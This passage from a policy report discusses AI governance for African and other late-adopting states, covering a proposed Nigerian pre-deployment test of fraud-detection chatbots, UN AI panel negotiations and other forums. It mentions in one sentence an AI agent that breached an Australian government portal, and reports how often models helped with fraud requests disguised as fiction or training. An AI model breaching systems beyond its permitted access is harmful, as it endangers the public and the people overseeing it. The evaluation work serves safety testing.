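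Segun and colleagues count damage to jobs, democracy and the environment as safety problems. Most of their examples are present harms, such as police use of facial recognition in Uganda and AI-generated hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war. Much of the work at the network's institutes is about what the most capable models could do, including help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Others argue more directly that local harms should come first. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) argues that people experience AI's harms in particular places, so global governance is necessary but not enough. Its main concerns are dependence on foreign technology, extraction of data and exploitative work. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* puts elections, deepfakes, misinformation and gender-based violence near the top of its priorities.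 *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports no work on anti-Black racism in the AI safety literature it reviewed, and warns against building that omission into how people evaluate and regulate AI.

The argument for focusing on local harms is strong for a government with few specialists. An official in Lusaka can order a bank to correct a lending model but cannot make a developer in California run another test for biological risks. Officials also have evidence about local harms that foreign standard-setters lack, as Kenya's central bank did with mobile money. But a government that leaves advanced AI entirely to others is still exposed to its risks. The agent that breached Australia's portal could as easily have breached one in Zambia, where the government might have been even less likely to detect it.

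### A test for Nigerian banks

Nigeria has an opportunity to write its own safety standard. In March 2026 its central bank ordered banks, mobile money operators and other financial companies to install automated systems against money laundering, including AI for fraud detection. Banks have 18 months to comply and most others have 24. They must audit the systems every year after installation, but the order does not specify any test before installation.

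*Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) proposes a way to test AI systems before deployment that takes account of where they will be used. According to central bank figures, 87.5% of Nigerian financial technology companies already use AI to detect fraud. The EU's AI Act would be little help as a model because its high-risk list leaves out fraud detection. The four well-known safety benchmarks that Uduimoh and colleagues examined contain no Nigerian bank messages.

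They built a test kit called SafeAlert. It has 150 messages (66 genuine, 58 scams and 26 that are merely suspicious) and 160 requests for help with fraud, some disguised as fiction or staff training. They ran six models without instructions, then with general safety instructions, and finally with instructions that named Nigerian banks and explained local scams. Four of the models show how much the results can differ:

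| Model | Helped with fraud, no instructions | Helped with fraud, Nigerian instructions | Flagged genuine messages, Nigerian instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 99.4% | 0.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 5.6% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.3% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 21.3% | 0.0% | 9.1% |

A model could do well on one task and badly on the other. With the Nigerian instructions, Mistral Small almost never helped a fraudster, but it treated nearly half of the genuine bank messages as suspicious or fraudulent. Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini both raised slightly more of these false alarms with the Nigerian instructions than with the general ones.

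Suppose that a payment company in Lagos wants a chatbot to tell customers whether a message is a scam. Under the proposal, the central bank could check the company's report in five steps:

1. **The system.** Which model and instructions did the company test, and are they the ones customers will use?
2. **False alarms.** How many genuine messages did the chatbot flag? Llama flagged 4 of 66, or 6.1%.
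3. **Missed scams.** How many scams did it fail to identify? Llama missed about 15 of 58, or 25.9%.
4. **Help for fraudsters.** How often did it refuse to write a scam message?
5. **Effect of instructions.** How do the results change when the company adds local instructions?

Uduimoh and colleagues measured missed scams but did not include them in the three results a report must contain. The central bank should add them, because the choice between models can depend on them. If customers ask about 9,000 genuine messages and 1,000 scams, Llama would flag about 545 genuine messages and miss about 259 scams. Grok 3 Mini would flag about 818 genuine messages but miss about 34 scams. A regulator would have to decide how many false alarms to accept to prevent one fraud, and the proposal does not set a pass mark.

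The proposal has three tiers. The lightest covers only how well the system sorts messages, and the middle one adds the requests for help with fraud. The strictest, meant for fraud detection systems, uses all three sets of instructions and has an independent party verify the results.

The kit is too small to set a legal limit. With 66 genuine messages, four mistakes are consistent with a true error rate from about 2% to 15%, so the test cannot show that Llama raises fewer false alarms than Grok 3 Mini. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, in English only, although Nigerian scammers also use Pidgin. One person scored all 2,880 answers to the fraud requests. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. A bank could fix much of this by testing current models on thousands of its own alerts and on scams its customers have reported. It would need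 to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

Running all six models cost less than $2.50 in fees, so cost is no obstacle. Labelling the messages was harder because it needed someone who knew what a real Nigerian bank alert looks like. Uduimoh and colleagues also want the AU to add tests of this kind to its guidance on buying AI, and suggest that Kenya and Ghana could adapt the method using their own messages.

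Three academics at one Nigerian and two American universities have proposed this, and no regulator has adopted it yet. But Nigeria's central bank already licenses the companies, and it could add the test to its existing order without a new law. The developers would not have to agree, because a bank can run the test through the same paid interface it uses to serve its customers.

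## What late adopters have won in international AI talks

Imposing duties on developers abroad, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities or reporting incidents, would probably require an agreement between governments. African and other developing states negotiate about AI mainly in the UN General Assembly.

### From two resolutions to a compact

The UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed the March resolution and China proposed the July one. According to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), the American text already linked AI governance to sustainable development and the digital divide. The Chinese text was about "capacity-building", the UN's term for helping countries gain skills, equipment and working institutions. Since both leading AI powers were offering help, developing states didn't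 have to fight to get the subject onto the agenda, but neither resolution obliged anyone to fund that help.

The UN's new AI bodies originated with an expert advisory group that the secretary-general, António Guterres, convened in 2023. The group found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined. As Research ICT Africa recounts, the group recommended a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a regular policy dialogue. UN members agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

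In the compact, governments also called for partnerships on datasets, affordable computing power and AI suited to local languages and cultures. The Stimson Center notes that the UN has set up no mechanism to create these partnerships, and that the wording seems to leave this to individual states.

### What the Group of 77 asked for

The compact didn't settle how the panel and the dialogue would work, so governments negotiated the details from January to August 2025, in talks led by Costa Rica and Spain. Most developing countries negotiated through the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 states that usually speaks jointly with China. Kenya represented the coalition throughout, as the Group of 77 (2025) acknowledged when the talks ended.

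The coalition set out its demands in two statements, in February and March (both Group of 77). The table compares these demands with a June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), and the final resolution of 26 August, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| What the Group of 77 wanted | June draft | Final resolution |
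|---|---|---|
| A panel run by governments, which would elect its leaders | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The same |
| Fair representation of regions | Geographic and gender balance | Also candidates from countries at different technological levels, and at most two members per nationality |
| New studies on gaps in knowledge about developing countries | Reviews of existing research | The same |
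| Strong provisions on capacity-building | "Capacity gaps", as a topic for discussion | A longer topic covering AI applications, computing power and skills, and encouragement to UN agencies to help |
| A separate track for governments, including work on standards | One meeting for everybody, with a segment for governments | The same |
| A fixed location | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 | The two cities alternate |
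| Openness about funding | Voluntary contributions | Voluntary contributions, made public |

The coalition gained most on capacity-building, which it called its first priority, but the gain is in wording, not funding. The UN has to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources", and travel money for poorer delegations depends on donors.

The Group of 77 suffered its largest defeat over control of the panel. It wanted to follow the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary of each major report line by line and a full cycle of reports takes five to seven years. The EU put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Leaving control with the experts may serve poor countries better. Annual reports would leave no time for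 line-by-line approval, and governments with large AI companies could have used that process to weaken unwelcome findings.

The coalition also wanted the dialogue to have a definite outcome. According to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the third draft provided for consultations on a resolution about AI governance. The fourth, which the United Nations published in July, replaced this with negotiations on a declaration. The final text provides only for consultations between governments in 2027 to agree on "common understandings". The drafts do not show who asked for the change.

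### Eight African members out of forty

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, and Guterres recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. Sorting the members' nationalities into the UN's regional groups gives this result:

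| Regional group | Panel members | Share of panel | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% |
| Western Europe, North America and others | 15 | 38% | 15% |

Africa's share of the panel is close to its share of the world's population and far above its share of seats on the committees that write AI standards. Nationality is only a rough guide to where members work. Rita Orji, the Nigerian member, is a professor at Dalhousie University in Canada, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso is a professor in Luxembourg and founded an AI centre in his home country. He told AI4D, an African research network, that he would argue for assessments centred on people's lives in developing countries.

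The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its AI panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, called the panel and the dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against the appointments. Developing states helped to defeat the strongest AI power in an open vote, but they had the EU and China on their side.

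The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva that July. The report found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). It also attributed the divide between countries to differences in their ability to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it, which supports the Group of 77's case. The panel's leaders, Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

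### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it under a rule that pairs a developing country with a developed one.

Three months earlier, the Group of 77 (2026) had asked the chairs for travel support and more time for governments to speak. It also wanted the meeting to discuss jobs, AI's use of energy, water and minerals, the accountability of private companies, and money for a Global Fund on AI. Because many of its delegations are small, it asked the chairs to keep avoiding simultaneous sessions. But the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the session on bridging AI divides for the same two hours as the one on AI's social and economic effects, so a country with one delegate in Geneva had to choose between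 its main priority and the session on jobs.

More than 1,500 written submissions arrived before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The South Centre sided with the governments, and its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South.

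The chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI can help development if countries build capacity as well as gain access to it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs sustained investment.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
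- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Nothing in the four areas obliges a developer to test a model, disclose results or report an incident. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments did not negotiate the summary, which reduces its political weight.

Money for capacity-building is still a proposal. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the Global Fund on AI, according to the United Nations. That is about 1% of the $285.9 billion that private investors put into AI in the United States in 2025. He later said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, and that more than 20 countries had named centres for a UN network on AI skills (The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*).

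### The G20, India, BRICS and China's new organisation

Developing countries have also hosted or founded forums of their own, where they can set the agenda.

South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025 and devoted one of its three task forces to AI. At the Johannesburg summit in November, which the United States boycotted, the leaders welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative proposed by South Africa and the African Union. It aims to widen access to computing power, training and representative data, but it is a voluntary platform with no fixed contributions. South Africa also lost control of the agenda after a year, when the presidency passed to the United States.

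India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The series began in Britain in 2023, and this was its first summit in a developing country. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration that stressed access to AI. AI companies, including Indian ones, also promised to improve their testing across languages and cultures. The African safety researchers who proposed tests in more than 25 languages want much the same thing. Though also voluntary, the companies' promise is the closest these talks have come to a safety commitment that reflects late adopters' needs.

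The BRICS countries, which include South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia as well as China, India, Brazil and Russia, issued a statement on AI at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. It called for the UN to lead global AI governance and for developing countries to have more access to the technology. The statement gave African members' demands the backing of a leading AI power, but it was not binding.

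Later that month China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries had signed its founding agreement by July 2026. Participants in a policy discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought it offered more optics than clear commitments. They also feared that it and Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and AI supply chains, would further divide the world into two camps. Although the plan is China's, founding members may gain a say in how the organisation develops.

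### Seats, capacity and safety

| Forum | Seats or agenda | Capacity-building | Safety duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 8 of 40 members are African | Assessments open to all countries | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to every state, with one chair from a developing country | A main topic, with a fund proposed | None |
| G20 under South Africa | Agenda for one year | Voluntary initiative for Africa | None |
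| India AI Impact Summit | Agenda for one summit | Voluntary declaration | Voluntary promise on testing across languages |
| BRICS | Three African members | Call for wider access | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Places for founding members | Promises of cooperation | None so far |

Late adopters do best in the first two columns. The General Assembly's longer clause on capacity-building passes the test of origin, because the Group of 77 had pressed for it since February 2025. It is weaker on the test of opposition, because the United States and China had both sponsored resolutions on the subject a year earlier. The longer clause does not require anyone to act differently.

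The panel's make-up is stronger evidence of influence. UN experts proposed the panel, but the Group of 77 pressed for regional balance, and eight Africans now help to write the UN's assessments. The United States voted against the result, but it opposed the UN's role, and no major power seems to have objected to African scientists taking part.

Developing states hardly asked for safety duties, so not winning them was not a failure. In February 2025 the Group of 77 suggested five topics for the panel under "opportunities" and one under "risks", though it said the lists were incomplete. Its 2026 request to discuss companies' accountability came closest to a demand on developers.

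Putting capacity first is reasonable for a government that has nobody to check whether developers meet their duties. But governments can ask for both capacity-building and duties on developers. Requiring developers to tell governments about serious incidents would cost African treasuries almost nothing, whereas capacity-building depends on outside funding.

The UN has also excluded military uses from both the panel and the dialogue. African governments must therefore use the UN's separate weapons talks to press for the treaty on autonomous weapons that the AU wants. The Stimson Center reports that African policymakers mostly discuss these weapons behind closed doors.

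### How united are developing countries?

Cai and Guan argue that the Global South is too divided to form a third pole alongside the leading powers. They sort its countries by what each is able to do and what it wants from AI governance, which gives four types:

- Most AU members put development first and use AI policy to serve it.
- Southeast Asian countries balance several sets of rules and adapt them for their own use.
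- India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enough resources to seek technology and rules of their own.
- Pacific and Caribbean states depend on frameworks from UNESCO and regional organisations.

They argue that capability matters most, because it limits which policies a government can choose. They count about 260 data centres in Africa, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. But they credit developing countries with "limited but meaningful agency". They expect loose coalitions on single issues, such as the price of computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI in public services.

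The UN talks partly support this. More than 130 countries kept a common position for eight months, but on broad demands that India and Burundi could both support. The most precise proposal in the earlier cases, the African limit on interference from phones, came from 30 governments that shared a single problem. Cai and Guan's categories are coarse. They group Kenya, which belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, with African states that have no AI strategy. Cai and Guan published at China's World AI Conference, and their conclusion that capability matters more than seats resembles China's request that the panel treat capacity-building as a core issue. That is a reason to check their argument, but the evidence from standards committees supports it.

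Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, put more weight on exclusion. They use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that richer countries have marginalised. They argue that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are gaining influence, though most of these countries did not help write them.

African AI policies differ from European ones in places. The AU's strategy groups risks into environmental, system-level and structural risks and threats to African values, whereas the EU ranks uses of AI by how dangerous they are. A 2023 Nigerian bill lists ethical principles and asks for risk assessments, but it has no risk levels and, unlike the OECD's principles, does not cover sustainability and inclusive growth. A Kenyan bill from the same year would have set up a professional society for AI and robotics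 and introduced licences for the technology. Okolo and Raji judge the Nigerian bill too thin to govern AI, and critics said the Kenyan one had weak enforcement. Although both bills were drafted domestically, neither is a good model for other countries.

The AU included AI's environmental harms in its strategy, and the Group of 77 asked the Geneva chairs to discuss them. They are not among the four areas of agreement, but the scientific panel plans a separate paper on AI and the environment. Many people outside Africa share the concern, so the panel might have taken it up even if the AU and the Group of 77 had not raised it.

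### Designs that would give late adopters more say

| Design | What it would fix | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Leading countries could not simply overrule the rest | Companies and powerful states could ignore the result |
| Regional seats | Poor countries would see drafts early and could comment | One or two members can be outnumbered or unprepared |
| Funded technical staff | Governments could write detailed proposals and defend them | Donors could influence the agenda |
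| Regional testing centres | Negotiators would have evidence on local languages and uses | Developers could refuse access to unreleased models |

Equal votes matter most when leading countries need an agreement, as Europe did over the 700 MHz band. The United States lost the vote on the scientific panel, but its companies can ignore the panel's reports without consequences.

Regional seats help only if countries get them early enough to influence the rules. Kenya joined meetings of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a guest after the consultation on simpler identity checks had closed. An AI body would avoid this problem if it gave each region a place in its drafting group and the region's other countries could instruct their representative.

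Funded staff would deal with the shortage of specialists that weakened African participation in phone standards. For illustration, suppose that African governments shared a team of 20 full-time specialists, each at an assumed $150,000 a year including travel. The team would cost $3 million a year, or 0.1% of the Global Fund's target, and could follow every session in Geneva and arrive with draft text. Donors paid for the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's early work on finance rules, but even small contributions from African governments would make a shared AI team more independent.

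Regional AI testing centres need not be expensive, because testing a model takes far less computing power than building one. In *South-South AI Collaboration*, Sharma and Munga (2026) describe a publicly owned supercomputing centre in South Africa that also serves researchers from elsewhere in southern Africa. They warn that earlier schemes between developing countries suffered from unclear responsibilities and unsteady funding. Farming methods that Brazil shared with Mozambique damaged soils until local farmers and researchers adapted them. A testing centre in Nairobi would likewise need Hausa speakers to write its Hausa tests.

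Cai and Guan want countries to recognise each other's tests and supervised trials. If ten central banks accepted one centre's results, a company could test a fraud detection system once and sell it in ten countries. Developers would have more reason to cooperate with that centre than with any single regulator, just as manufacturers preferred a phone standard that many countries shared.

Late adopters already have seats and votes at the UN but few specific proposals to put forward, so money for staff and testing would probably help them more than additional seats. A predictable timetable would also help. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a sequenced plan of priorities for the dialogue, which would let small delegations prepare for one subject at a time.

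### Are universal bodies too slow and too weak?

Almost 22 months passed between the Global Digital Compact and the first dialogue. According to the UN panel, the size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grew roughly eightfold to fortyfold over those 22 months. The two-day meeting could not produce binding rules, and the General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the dialogue and the panel continue. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue* compares the arrangement with climate accords and nuclear treaties whose promises failed for lack of accountability and enforcement.

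Small groups do not always move faster. FATF took almost 14 years to turn its first guidance on financial inclusion into a binding rule. The EU has just delayed its AI Act's duties for high-risk uses by 16 months. The G7, with seven rich members, runs a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, but its leaders did not mention the scheme in the texts from their June 2026 summit.

A body open to every country can still make strong rules, as the ITU's radio treaty shows. But a country that ignores the radio treaty risks interference with its own networks, whereas governments can ignore the UN's texts on AI without a comparable loss. Changing the membership would not make those texts much stronger.

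Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, argue for relying more on regional bodies and the G20. They analysed 327 documents from the AU, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific groupings, and found that all four share the same ten priorities but pursue them differently. They see helping members build skills as a form of enforcement, because governments that might resist penalties comply when their peers support them. Their evidence comes from documents, so it doesn't show whether members comply. Regional cooperation also can't reach a developer outside the region, so late adopters still need global talks on advanced models.

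The strongest reply to the charge of weakness is that universal talks could produce narrower rules. Some participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the UN would achieve little in the near term unless the United States and China cooperated on particular problems, such as responding to incidents involving open models. Even rivals may want a warning about an incident that crosses their borders. The governments meeting in New York in May 2027 to work on common understandings could start with a rule that developers must promptly notify any country their systems have harmed.
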